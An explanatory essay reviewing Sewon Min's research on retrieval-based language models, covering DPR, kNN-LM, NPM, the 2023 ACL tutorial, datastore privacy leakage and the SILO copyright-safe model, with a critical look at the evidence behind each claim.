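# Sewon Min's case for language models that keep their knowledge in a datastore

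## How a language model can use a store of text: the models of 2020 to early 2023

Sewon Min is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Since her doctoral work at the University of Washington, she has argued that a language model should look up much of its knowledge in a store of text instead of holding all of it in its trained weights. Her dissertation, *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* (2024), brings together her doctoral work.

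A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital city of Ontario is" it might give "Toronto" 0.52 and "Ottawa" 0.31. A parametric language model computes these probabilities using only its parameters, the numerical weights adjusted during training on a large body of text. It no longer uses that text after training, so anything it can recall about Ontario must be stored in the weights. The weights have no separate entry for each fact that someone could correct.

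The alternative is to keep the text and search it. Min, Akari Asai, Zexuan Zhong and Danqi Chen taught a tutorial on the subject at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their slides, *Definition & Preliminaries*, define a retrieval-based language model as one that uses an external datastore when it runs. The datastore holds at least billions of tokens of raw text, with no labels or database structure. An index over the text takes a query and returns the few entries most similar to it. This design is attractive because people can add to the text, inspect it or delete from it without retraining anything.

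Min calls these models "nonparametric language models", although they have many parameters. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) take the word from statistics in *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, a journal article that shares the dissertation's title. Designers fix the capacity of a parametric model in advance, while the effective complexity of a nonparametric model grows with the data it can consult. By this definition, the old n-gram models, which keep a table of word sequences counted from a corpus, are also nonparametric.

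### The random-label experiments

Part of the motivation came from a puzzle about prompts. If a user writes a prompt with a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and adds an unmarked review, the model will usually mark it correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many took the name literally, believing that the model was learning the task from the examples.

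Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested that belief by replacing every correct label in the examples with one drawn at random from the permitted set. They put 16 examples in each prompt and left the inputs unchanged. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They ran each model in two ways, predicting the label from the input or scoring the input given each label, and counted each combination as a model, for a total of 12. They used 26 datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of them. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models, and the average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

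Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When the team replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did no better overall than prompts with no examples. So the examples do show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the prompt is laid out. The model seems to have learned the link between a glowing review and the word "positive" in training.

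In the 2025 article Min and colleagues write that this finding motivated their work on models that "explicitly retrieve data instead of memorizing it". The implied argument is that a model already drawing on patterns in its training text might as well consult the text. This account can fit only the later models, since Min's best-known retrieval paper dates from 2020, two years before the label experiments. The inference is also loose, because telling a good review from a bad one is a skill, and a datastore mostly supplies facts and wording. The experiments give a reason to doubt that models learn much from a prompt, but they don't show that lookup would work better.

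Other researchers challenged the finding, and the 2025 article responds to them. Kim and colleagues (2022) reported that random labels can seriously hurt performance, depending on the dataset and how the prompt is set up. Min and her co-authors reply that the harm appears in particular settings and that the best-performing setting is barely affected. Wei and colleagues (2023) reported that large models can follow deliberately reversed labels. Min and her co-authors reply that models without instruction tuning (further training to follow directions) stay near chance at every size, so some unknown variant of that tuning probably explains the ability. This is a substantial concession, because it means some tuned models evidently can learn a new mapping from the prompt. The 2022 result is therefore safest as a claim about plain next-token predictors.

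### Retrieval-in-context

The simplest way to use a datastore is to search it and paste the results into the model's input. Most people now call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The architecture slides of the 2023 tutorial *Retrieval-based LM* use the unfinished sentence "World Cup 2022 was the last with 32 teams, before the increase to" as an example. The system sends these words to the index as a query, and the index returns a passage about the 2026 tournament expanding to 48 teams. The system puts the passage in front of the unfinished sentence, and the language model, which needs no modification, continues with "48".

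Everything then depends on the search. The standard tool before 2020 was BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It has trouble with "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" when the useful passage speaks of "the villain Sauron". Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, a paper with Min as third author, replaced word matching with learned vectors. They cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, once and in advance. A second network does the same for the question when it arrives, and the score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors:

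sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The question and passage are combined only in that product, so the passage vectors can be computed in advance and stored in an index. A search then quickly returns the 20 to 100 highest-scoring passages.

To train the two networks, the team needed pairs of a question q and a passage p⁺ that answers it, along with some passages p⁻ that do not. The loss for one question is

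−log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻)) ) ]

which falls as the right passage outscores the wrong ones. Good wrong passages are the hard part. Karpukhin's team processed questions in batches of 128 and let the right passages for the other 127 questions serve as wrong ones for each. This costs almost nothing, because the vectors already exist. They added one decoy per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer.

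On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Dense Passage Retrieval's top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. A thousand training pairs were enough for it to beat BM25 on that dataset. The exception was SQuAD, where Dense Passage Retrieval scored 63.2% and BM25 68.8%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which made keyword matching easier. Replacing BM25 with Dense Passage Retrieval also raised answer accuracy on Natural Questions from 32.6% to 41.5% with the same answering model.

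That answering model only picked out a span of words from a passage. Later in 2020, Lewis and colleagues attached the retriever to a text generator and coined the term RAG. By early 2023, two groups, one including Min, were adding passages to the input of large models without changing the models' weights. With longer text, researchers also had to decide which part of it to search with and how often to search. Suppose the World Cup sentence ends a long report on the United States beating Iran. A search on the whole report returns the score of the match, which doesn't help predict the next word, whereas a search on the last sentence finds the figure of 48 teams. Searching again every few tokens improves predictions further but makes the model slower. The length of the model's input also limits how many passages can be added.

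Min and others organised a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, EfficientQA, that tested whether it was better to use memory for text or for parameters. Entrants built self-contained question-answering systems, and in the restricted tracks code, text and parameters all counted towards one size limit. According to the 2025 article, every top submission kept a corpus to search. Under a limit of 500 mebibytes, a small parametric model supplied by the organisers scored 17.6%, and the two leading entries scored 33.4% and 32.1%. With 6 gibibytes the best system reached 53.3%, almost matching the 54.0% of the best system with no limit. However, short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia are especially well suited to lookup systems.

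### kNN-LM

When retrieved passages are pasted into the input, the parameters still make the final prediction. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) instead applied the datastore to the model's output probabilities. Min was not an author, but her later models build directly on this one. The paper starts from the idea that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. An English speaker who cannot name any of Dickens's novels can still tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should be followed by the same words.

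To build the datastore, a trained model passes once over a corpus. For every token in the corpus it saves a vector that represents the words before the token, together with the token itself. At the time of use the model computes the same kind of vector for the current context x and fetches the nearest stored ones, 1,024 of them in the experiments. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d), so close matches count for much more than distant ones. The probability that the store gives to a next token y is the weight of the neighbours followed by y, divided by the weight of all the neighbours:

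P_store(y | x) = Σ (neighbours followed by y) exp(−d) / Σ (all neighbours) exp(−d)

The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

P(y | x) = λ · P_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_param(y | x)

Here λ is the weight on the datastore's prediction, as in Khandelwal and colleagues' work. Some later papers use λ for the weight on the parameters' prediction, so their λ is one minus the λ used here.

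In her dissertation, Min uses a line from Harry Potter in which a jet of coloured light flies towards Harry, and the model has to supply the colour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search finds three stored contexts at distances 1, 1 and 2, followed by "green", "green" and "red". Their weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to 0.871. The store therefore gives "green" a probability of 0.736 / 0.871, or about 0.84. If the parameters alone give "green" a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.52.

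If both "green" entries are deleted, only "red" is left, so the store gives "green" a probability of 0 and the mixture falls to 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. (In a real datastore, the next-nearest contexts would take the deleted entries' places.) The deletion immediately removes the store's whole contribution but leaves the parameters' contribution unchanged, and if the model trained on the deleted pages, some of that 0.20 may come from them. In the paper's first experiment, the model had trained on all the text in the datastore, because the datastore was its own training text. Deleting a text from a datastore removes its influence only if the model never trained on it, a condition that Min set out to meet in later work on copyrighted text.

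Khandelwal's team reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On a standard Wikipedia benchmark, a model of 247 million parameters improved from 18.65 to 16.12 when the team added its training text as a datastore. A second experiment gave stronger support to the case Min would later make. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and one trained on the full 3 billion scored 15.17. With the 3 billion tokens as a datastore and no further training, the first of these models scored 13.73. At least for a model of this size and by this measure, searching the text worked better than training on it.

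The method also helped a model predict unfamiliar text, though less than training on that kind of text did. A model trained on Wikipedia scored 34.84 on a collection of books, and giving it a datastore of books to search improved its score to 20.47. A model trained on books scored 11.89. The best λ was 0.25 on familiar text and 0.65 on the books, so the datastore received most of the weight when the text was unfamiliar.

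kNN-LM needs more storage than retrieval-in-context because it stores a vector for every token rather than for every passage. For Wikipedia, the tutorial slides give 4 billion entries for kNN-LM and 13 million for retrieval-in-context.

### NPM

Min's own design from this period removes the mixing. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes NPM, a model that fills a blank in a sentence by choosing a phrase from a corpus. An ordinary model must assemble its answer from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but NPM has no such output vocabulary. Given "Hagios Demetrios is located in" followed by a blank, it can find a corpus sentence calling Saint Demetrius the patron saint of Thessaloniki and copy the city's name as a single phrase. A model with a standard vocabulary would need four tokens to produce the name.

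There are far too many possible phrases to store a vector for each, so NPM stores one for each token and represents a phrase by its first and last tokens. It replaces the blank with two markers, computes a vector for each, and searches the corpus for tokens whose vectors are close to either one. A phrase scores well when its first token matches the first marker and its last token matches the second, and NPM sums the phrase's score over all the places where it occurs.

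Training has to teach the network to put a blank near the phrase that belongs in it. The team hid phrases that also occurred in some other sequence of the same batch. Call the vectors at the two markers s and e. The loss for one blank is

−log [ Σ (S⁺) exp(sim(s, y)) / Σ (S⁺ and S⁻) exp(sim(s, y)) ] − log [ Σ (E⁺) exp(sim(e, y)) / Σ (E⁺ and E⁻) exp(sim(e, y)) ]

where y runs over token vectors from the other sequences. S⁺ holds the first tokens of the hidden phrase wherever it reappears, and S⁻ holds every other token. E⁺ and E⁻ do the same for last tokens. If the hidden phrase is "the Seattle Seahawks", the loss pulls s towards "the" and e towards "Seahawks" in another passage about the team, and pushes both away from everything else.

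Ideally, training would compare each blank with the whole corpus, but billions of comparisons at each step would take too much computation. As in Dense Passage Retrieval, each blank is instead compared only with text in the same batch, which holds 512 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens. Where they could, the team filled batches with sequences from the same document, which made a repeated phrase likely to mean the same thing and the wrong answers plausible enough for the model to learn from. They started from RoBERTa, an existing model with 354 million parameters, and trained it on 13 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news.

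NPM performed well for its size. With no task-specific training, it averaged 76.4 on nine classification tasks, compared with 72.1 for RoBERTa and 73.4 for GPT-2 with kNN-LM. GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger than NPM, averaged 69.5 with a correction to its output probabilities and 60.2 without it. On two fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge, NPM beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 could read passages retrieved by BM25. On three other knowledge tests, it beat models up to 37 times its size. The gap was widest for rare names. On translating names into languages with other scripts, NPM scored 52.4, while a 13-billion-parameter model with retrieved passages scored 24.6.

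NPM could also be updated without retraining. The team replaced the 2019 Wikipedia in its datastore with the 2022 edition and tested it on questions whose answers had changed between those years. Accuracy rose from 2.9% to 17.5%, and it stayed about the same on questions whose answers had not changed. But a small T5 model with BM25 passages improved from 3.0% to 20.1% on the questions with changed answers, so easy updating is an advantage of datastores in general and not specific to NPM.

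NPM answered 10.8% of Natural Questions correctly, while the Dense Passage Retrieval system, which had been trained on such questions, answered 41.5%. NPM also depended on BM25, the kind of keyword search it might have been expected to replace, to first narrow the corpus to three passages. Without that step, its score on one set of factual fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 34.5 to 16.1. The vectors for English Wikipedia took up 70 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 terabytes of disk. On a classification task, NPM handled about 8 queries a second, compared with 36 for RoBERTa, though it was much faster than the larger models it matched on accuracy.

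NPM's biggest limitation was that it could fill in blanks but could not easily write a paragraph. When Min and her colleagues turned to copyrighted text in 2023, they went back to the two designs that could write paragraphs, retrieval-in-context and kNN-LM.

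## The ACL 2023 tutorial: the reasons given and the weaknesses admitted

Asai, Min, Zhong and Chen gave their tutorial, *Retrieval-based Language Models and Applications* (2023), in Toronto on the afternoon of 9 July. Asai and Min were doctoral students at the University of Washington, Zhong was a doctoral student at Princeton, and Chen taught there. Chen gave the introduction and closed with ten minutes on open problems. Min presented the definition and the architectures, Zhong the training methods and Asai the applications. In the published proposal, Asai and colleagues estimated that 80% of the work they covered would be by other people. The tutorial therefore surveys what the field could claim in mid-2023, and its arguments belong to all four presenters.

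### Min's scheme for sorting the designs

Min asked what each design retrieves, how the model uses the result, and when it searches. Retrieval-in-context and kNN-LM fit easily into this scheme, and she compared them with several other systems. REALM (2020) retrieves passages once and uses them to fill in a missing word. Entities as Experts (2020) stores vectors for people, places and things.

The most ambitious was RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) built to handle many passages at once and described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in the datastore and retrieves each one along with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A small second network encodes this text, and extra attention layers in the main network let the model use it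 when predicting the next chunk. The retrieved text is never added to the input, so it doesn't use up any of the input's limited length.

| Design | What it retrieves | Where the model uses it | When it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Passages | Input | Once |
| Retrieval-in-context | Passages | Input | Every few tokens |
| RETRO | Passages | Middle layers | Every 64 tokens |
| kNN-LM | Tokens | Output | Every token |
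| Entities as Experts | Entities | Middle layers | At each mention of an entity |

Min's slides, *Retrieval-based LM*, also list the drawbacks of each choice. Adding passages to the input is simple but slow when there are many of them. Adding them in the middle layers, as RETRO does, is faster but requires training. Retrieving single tokens helps with rare patterns, but kNN-LM only adds up probabilities, so its network never processes the retrieved text together with the input. A store of entities is compact, with 6 million entries for Wikipedia, but software must detect the entities first.

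Some designs save time by searching only when necessary. FLARE (2023) drafts a sentence and searches if the model's confidence in it is low. In Min's example, the model drafts a claim that Joe Biden earned a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania. Its confidence is low, so FLARE searches and finds a passage about his degree from the University of Delaware.

In the slides *Retrieval-based LMs*, Zhong explains why it is hard to train the retriever and the language model together. Every change to the retriever's weights makes the stored vectors out of date, and encoding more than 100 million passages again takes a lot of computation. REALM rebuilt the index every 500 training steps. Rebuilding it 30 times less often lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.2% to 28.7%. RETRO avoids the problem by keeping its retriever fixed.

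### Rare facts

Asai and colleagues' introductory slides, which Chen presented, give five reasons for a datastore: parametric models miss rare facts, go out of date, give answers that are hard to check, leak private training data, and cost a lot to train and run.

The main evidence on rare facts came from Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by filling templates such as "In what city was … born?" with subjects from the Wikidata database. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered the questions from memory. Larger models did better overall, and GPT-3 answered 35% correctly, but most of the improvement was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion,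 while GPT-3 scored 19%.

The team next put one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question. With this help, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 rare questions. GPT-3 gained 7 points over the whole set, because retrieval corrected its answer on 17% of questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. In the cases where retrieval did harm, the paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time. Mallen's team got their best result, 46.5%, by using retrieval only for questions about less popular subjects and having GPT-3 write its own background passage for the rest. That was 5.3 points above any system that treated all questions alike.

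The PopQA results give good reason to look up rare facts, at least those with short answers in Wikipedia. They give much less reason to move common knowledge out of the parameters, since GPT-3's memory did at least as well as retrieval on popular subjects.

Longer answers are a harder test. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into statements of a single fact and checked them against Wikipedia. The score of a biography y is

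f(y) = (facts in y that Wikipedia supports) / (all facts in y)

and a system's FActScore is the average of f over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%.

Asai presented these scores as evidence that retrieval largely reduces invented facts. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the three products may differ in much more than search. And 71.5% is low for a system that could have scored 100% by finding the right Wikipedia page and copying it. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half between the best-known and the most obscure people, whereas earlier studies of short questions had found that retrieval still worked well on rare subjects. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported statements, a third each contradicted the wording of a single Wikipedia sentence. In one, PerplexityAI changed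 a baseball player's award from pitcher of the week to pitcher of the year.

### Updating and citations

Chen illustrated the problem of old knowledge with a chatbot that named Jack Dorsey as head of Twitter because its training data ended in September 2021. Asai's evidence that a datastore helps came from Atlas, a model with 11 billion parameters (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). A version of Atlas trained on 2017 data did well on questions about 2020 when given a 2020 datastore, whereas an ordinary model trained on 2017 data did badly.

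Together with the similar test of NPM, this makes updating one of the better-supported reasons. But updating depends on the model using the new text instead of what is stored in its parameters. Mallen et al. cite two earlier studies, Longpre et al. (2021) and Hung-Ting Chen et al. (2022), in which models sometimes ignored the retrieved text and answered from their parameters.

The same habit weakens the argument from citations. A citation gives the reader somewhere to check an answer, but it doesn't establish where the answer came from. Asai's slides, *Applications*, use work by Bohnet and colleagues (2022) to compare systems that search before answering with systems that answer first and then look for a passage to cite. In the second kind, the passage cannot have influenced the answer, however well it supports it. Human raters judged that searching first gave better-supported answers, but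 even then the model may have read the passage and ignored it. kNN-LM's predictions are easier to trace because its formula gives the exact weight of every stored token, but it doesn't show the sources of the part that comes from the parameters.

Citations in commercial products in 2023 often failed to show which sentences a reader could trust. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not, so readers could infer almost nothing about whether a sentence was right from the presence of a citation.

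### Private data

Language models can repeat private text from their training data. Chen suggested keeping such text in a datastore instead, where its owner can delete it. But two months before the tutorial, she and Zhong had co-written a study that undercuts this suggestion, *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers treated about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as private data and used GPT-2 as the language model. They simulated an outsider who could send the model text and see only its continuations and perplexity scores. They prompted the model with phrases that often come before a telephone number, email address or web address, and counted how many real ones it produced. They also counted the longer passages they could largely reconstruct.

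| Model | Perplexity on the emails | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the emails | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| GPT-2 with the emails in a datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Keeping the emails out of the parameters gave no real protection. The datastore leaked somewhat more identifiers than further training did, but slightly fewer passages. When the datastore and further training were used together, removing the identifiers from the datastore and the training text reduced the number recovered to zero and raised perplexity only from 16.12 to between 16.4 and 16.8. This works for telephone numbers because software can recognise their pattern. Huang and colleagues found only modest remedies for sensitive text with no fixed pattern.

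The study covers kNN-LM, and Huang and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to RETRO or Atlas. The study also assumes that strangers can query the model, so someone who searches their own email on their own machine does not face this attack. Asai and colleagues had warned in their tutorial proposal that a private corpus can leak, yet Asai's closing list of reasons to use retrieval included privacy and cited Huang's study.

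### Smaller models

On cost, Chen quoted the claim that RETRO "obtains comparable performance to GPT-3 on the Pile, despite using 25x fewer parameters". On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, Borgeaud and colleagues compared their model of 7.5 billion parameters not with GPT-3 but with Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion), which had already beaten GPT-3 on almost every part of the collection. RETRO beat both on most parts, but on mathematics problems and technical chat logs it did no better than a model of about the same size without a datastore. These comparisons measured how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions or follows instructions.

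RETRO used fewer parameters but needed a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens and an index of 93 terabytes. Some of its advantage came from finding near-copies of the test text in that datastore. On a Wikipedia benchmark, the full datastore reduced perplexity from 22.96 to 3.92, and Borgeaud's team attributed part of the drop to overlap that their filters had missed. They still found gains on passages that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text, and concluded that RETRO did more than copy.

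Later work made that conclusion less secure. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) questions whether eight tokens is a small enough overlap to rule out copying. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that RETRO's gain on a chunk correlates more strongly with the number of shared tokens (0.515) than with similarity of meaning (0.464). Copying is a good use of a datastore, but a model that predicts a page well because it has a copy has not matched the general ability of a model 25 times its size.

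RETRO's results on question answering were more modest. It correctly answered 45.5% of Natural Questions, against 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval and 54.7% for the best specialised system. Atlas's results were stronger evidence for small models. With only 64 training examples, it correctly answered over 42% of the same questions, 3 points more than a model with 50 times as many parameters.

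But Natural Questions favors models that can look things up. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Asai's slides show Atlas, given the same small number of examples, well behind both GPT-4 and Chinchilla, a parametric model with 70 billion parameters. Training Atlas on related exam questions raised its score to Chinchilla's level but not to GPT-4's. Ordinary models have since far surpassed GPT-4 and gained search tools.

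### What the presenters conceded

Chen devoted the last talk, *Challenges & Opportunities*, to unsolved problems. One was how to scale these models up. Researchers could use formulas called scaling laws to predict a parametric model's loss from its size, its training text and the computation spent on it, but no such formula included the size of the datastore. The existing systems varied too much to suggest one. For example, kNN-LM combined 250 million parameters with 3 billion tokens of text, while REPLUG, a retrieval-in-context system, combined 175 billion parameters with about 5 billion tokens. Researchers tested datastore size more systematically from 2024 on.

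Speed was another problem. Chen gave these figures for a model of 250 million parameters:

| System | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 18.65 | 3,600 |
| kNN-LM, approximate search | 16.23 | 300 |
| kNN-LM, exact search | 15.79 | 50 |

Approximate search kept most of the improvement but ran 12 times slower than the model alone, while exact search ran 72 times slower. The datastore in this test held 100 million tokens, far fewer than the billions in Min's definition.

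Lower perplexity did not mean better writing either. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a small GPT-2 model 5,000 openings from Wikipedia articles and had it continue each for 150 tokens, with and without a datastore. The datastore lowered perplexity on real text from 14.8 to 12.6, but automatic measures of the text the model generated showed no consistent gain. Three professional English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the plain model 51% of the time and kNN-LM 49%.

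Wang and colleagues traced this partly to the way perplexity averages over tokens. kNN-LM made better predictions for only 42% of tokens, but some of those improved a great deal. Suppose, for example, that the probability of the correct token falls from 0.50 to 0.45 at six places in a text and rises from 0.05 to 0.10 at four others. Perplexity improves from 5.0 to 4.1, although most of the predictions are worse. In a long passage, the many small losses can cancel out the few large gains. The search also became less reliable as the passage grew, probably because the model was using its own imperfect text as the query. The experiment used a small model whose datastore was its own training text, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from text the model has never seen.

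Chen's last example was reasoning in several steps. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film went to university. The passage with the answer may never mention the film, so a search for text similar to the question will probably miss it. Chen cited work by BehnamGhader and colleagues (2022), who found that language models also have trouble combining several statements once they have them. The remedies she listed break the question into parts and search for each in turn, first the director's name and then the director's education.

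## SILO: keeping copyrighted text out of the parameters, 2023

By mid-2023, authors and programmers were suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission. A developer could avoid such suits by training only on text that anyone may use, but little such text exists outside a few fields. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), joint first authors Min and Suchin Gururangan and their colleagues proposed a compromise. They trained a model's parameters only on low-risk text, meaning text in the public domain or under a permissive licence, and put high-risk text, which is copyrighted, restricted or of unknown licence, in a datastore.

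The proposal relies on text being easier to remove from a datastore than from a model's parameters. Once a model has trained on a book, its developer cannot easily trace the book's influence or remove it without retraining the model. Deleting the book from a datastore is simple, and SILO, unlike the model in Khandelwal's first experiment, does not train on the text in its datastore.

### The Open License Corpus

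To train the parameters, the team assembled the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens of mostly English text from 17 sources. They sorted it into public-domain text, text under permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache, and text under licences that require credit to the author. They treated all other text as high-risk, including ordinary web pages with no clear licence.

Min and her colleagues trained one model on each of three mixtures of training text and compared them with Pythia-1.4B, an open model of similar size and training compute. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which contains many copyrighted books and web pages.

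| Training text | Tokens | Largest parts | Average perplexity on 14 kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 31 billion | Law 86% | 29.1 |
| Public domain and permissive software licences | 100 billion | Code 59%, law 27% | 17.3 |
| All three licence levels | 228 billion | Science 31%, code 26%, Wikipedia 16% | 16.0 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 332 billion | Science 26%, web pages 25%, books 14% | 11.4 |

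The main experiments used the middle mixture. The team left out text that requires credit because it is unclear what giving credit would mean for a language model. It could mean listing the sources that contributed to each output. The main model was therefore not trained on Wikipedia, which requires credit.

The shortage is worst for modern prose. The full corpus has 2.9 billion tokens of books, nearly all old enough to be out of copyright, against 47 billion in the Pile. It has only 0.2 billion tokens of news. The main model did about as well as Pythia on court opinions (5.7 against 5.6) and slightly better on old books (12.5 against 13.1), but much worse on news (23.3 against 12.0). Min and colleagues found that the model fell further behind Pythia on kinds of text that shared fewer words and word pairs with the corpus, with a correlation of −0.72.

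### How much the datastore recovered

The main model has 1.3 billion parameters. The team then gave it a datastore of high-risk text and tested it on eight kinds of text it had not trained on. They tried kNN-LM and retrieval-in-context. For retrieval-in-context, they used BM25 to find a single block of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Test text | SILO, no datastore | With retrieval-in-context | With kNN-LM | Pythia, no datastore |
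|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Hospital notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

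The paper's best-known claim, that the datastore closes 90% of the gap, comes from the bottom row. Without a datastore, SILO scored 19.0 to Pythia's 11.3, a gap of 7.7 points. kNN-LM lowered SILO's score to 12.0, closing 7.0 points, or 91%, of the gap. Retrieval-in-context closed 2.1 points, or 27%.

The average makes the result look better than it is, because large wins on news and hospital notes offset losses elsewhere. On grant abstracts, Wikipedia, books and Amazon reviews, SILO with kNN-LM still trailed Pythia by 3 to 5 points, and the datastore had closed only about 55% of the average gap. Performance improved least on books, the subject of many of the lawsuits. It improved most on news, emails and hospital notes, which probably repeat names and stock phrases more than books do.

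The test conditions also favored SILO. Each kind of text had its own datastore, built from the same collection as the test text, so the model searched emails when predicting emails and reviews when predicting reviews. The team tuned the search settings separately for each datastore. A product would have to search everything at once or work out which datastore to use. Min and colleagues left a single combined datastore to future work.

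Pythia had no datastore in the main comparison. When the team added one using retrieval-in-context, Pythia's perplexity fell from 10.9 to 8.2 on a separate set of news text and from 7.6 to 6.3 on emails. In their 2025 article, Min and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia with kNN-LM beats SILO with kNN-LM. A developer with no legal worries would therefore do best to train on everything and add a datastore. SILO reduces the loss in performance from leaving text out of training but does not eliminate it.

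Most of that drop in performance comes from the parameters' own predictions. When the team replaced those predictions with Pythia's and kept SILO's vectors for the search, performance improved greatly. Replacing the vectors and keeping SILO's predictions helped much less. So a model trained mostly on code and law can recognise similar passages in a news story even though it is bad at continuing one. This helps explain the worse results of retrieval-in-context, which relies on the model to make sense of the unfamiliar passage.

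Larger datastores lowered perplexity steadily in every test, and the team suggested that datastores of more than a billion tokens might close the rest of the gap. But the search was already slow. On Wikipedia, SILO processed about 1,830 tokens a second without retrieval, 420 with retrieval-in-context, and 27 with kNN-LM over the full datastore. The test machine had a slow disk, so the difference might be smaller with a faster one.

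Perplexity is only a proxy for usefulness, so the team also tested SILO on ten classification tasks. Its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.1% with kNN-LM, just above Pythia's 70.8%. This is encouraging, but none of the tasks required the model to write anything, and six only required it to judge whether a review was positive or negative. On one of those six, a set of film reviews, SILO reached 67.9% and Pythia 80.4%. The team also used validation data to choose the datastore and settings for each task.

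In the introduction to the 2025 article, Min and colleagues write that the design "matches the performance of models trained on full web corpora", but in a lecture that spring, *A Retrieval-based Language Model at Scale*, Min told students that how to match a model trained on all data "remains open". The evidence better supports the lecture. SILO matched one small model, trained on the Pile, on an average of eight perplexity scores and on a set of easy classification tasks, and only a quarter of the Pile is web pages.

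### Attribution and opt-out

Min and colleagues illustrated attribution with the Harry Potter novels. In a passage from the sixth book, the Prime Minister hears of a mass breakout, and the model has to predict the name of the place. The closest stored context comes from the fourth book, where Sirius says who ordered him sent to Azkaban. The model can therefore give "Azkaban" a high probability and trace the prediction to the page it used.

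Such examples show only the best match. For books, kNN-LM combined 4,096 stored contexts at every token, so a full attribution for one sentence could list tens of thousands of entries, many of which would deserve little credit. In one example from computer code, the model has to continue "Kernel" with "module", and the best match is in a file with its author's name and licence at the top. The system could display that notice, but the author contributed only one very common word. The team suggested paying owners whenever their text contributed, which would require a rule for deciding which contributions count.

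To test opt-out, the team evaluated the model on each of the seven Harry Potter books in turn. The datastore never contained the test book, and it contained the other six in only one of two conditions. Average perplexity was 17.4 with no datastore, 12.9 with the other six books in it and 16.5 with them removed, so removing them eliminated about four-fifths of the datastore's benefit. Pythia scored 10.1, but it had trained on a collection containing the novels, so deleting them from a datastore could not remove their influence on its parameters.

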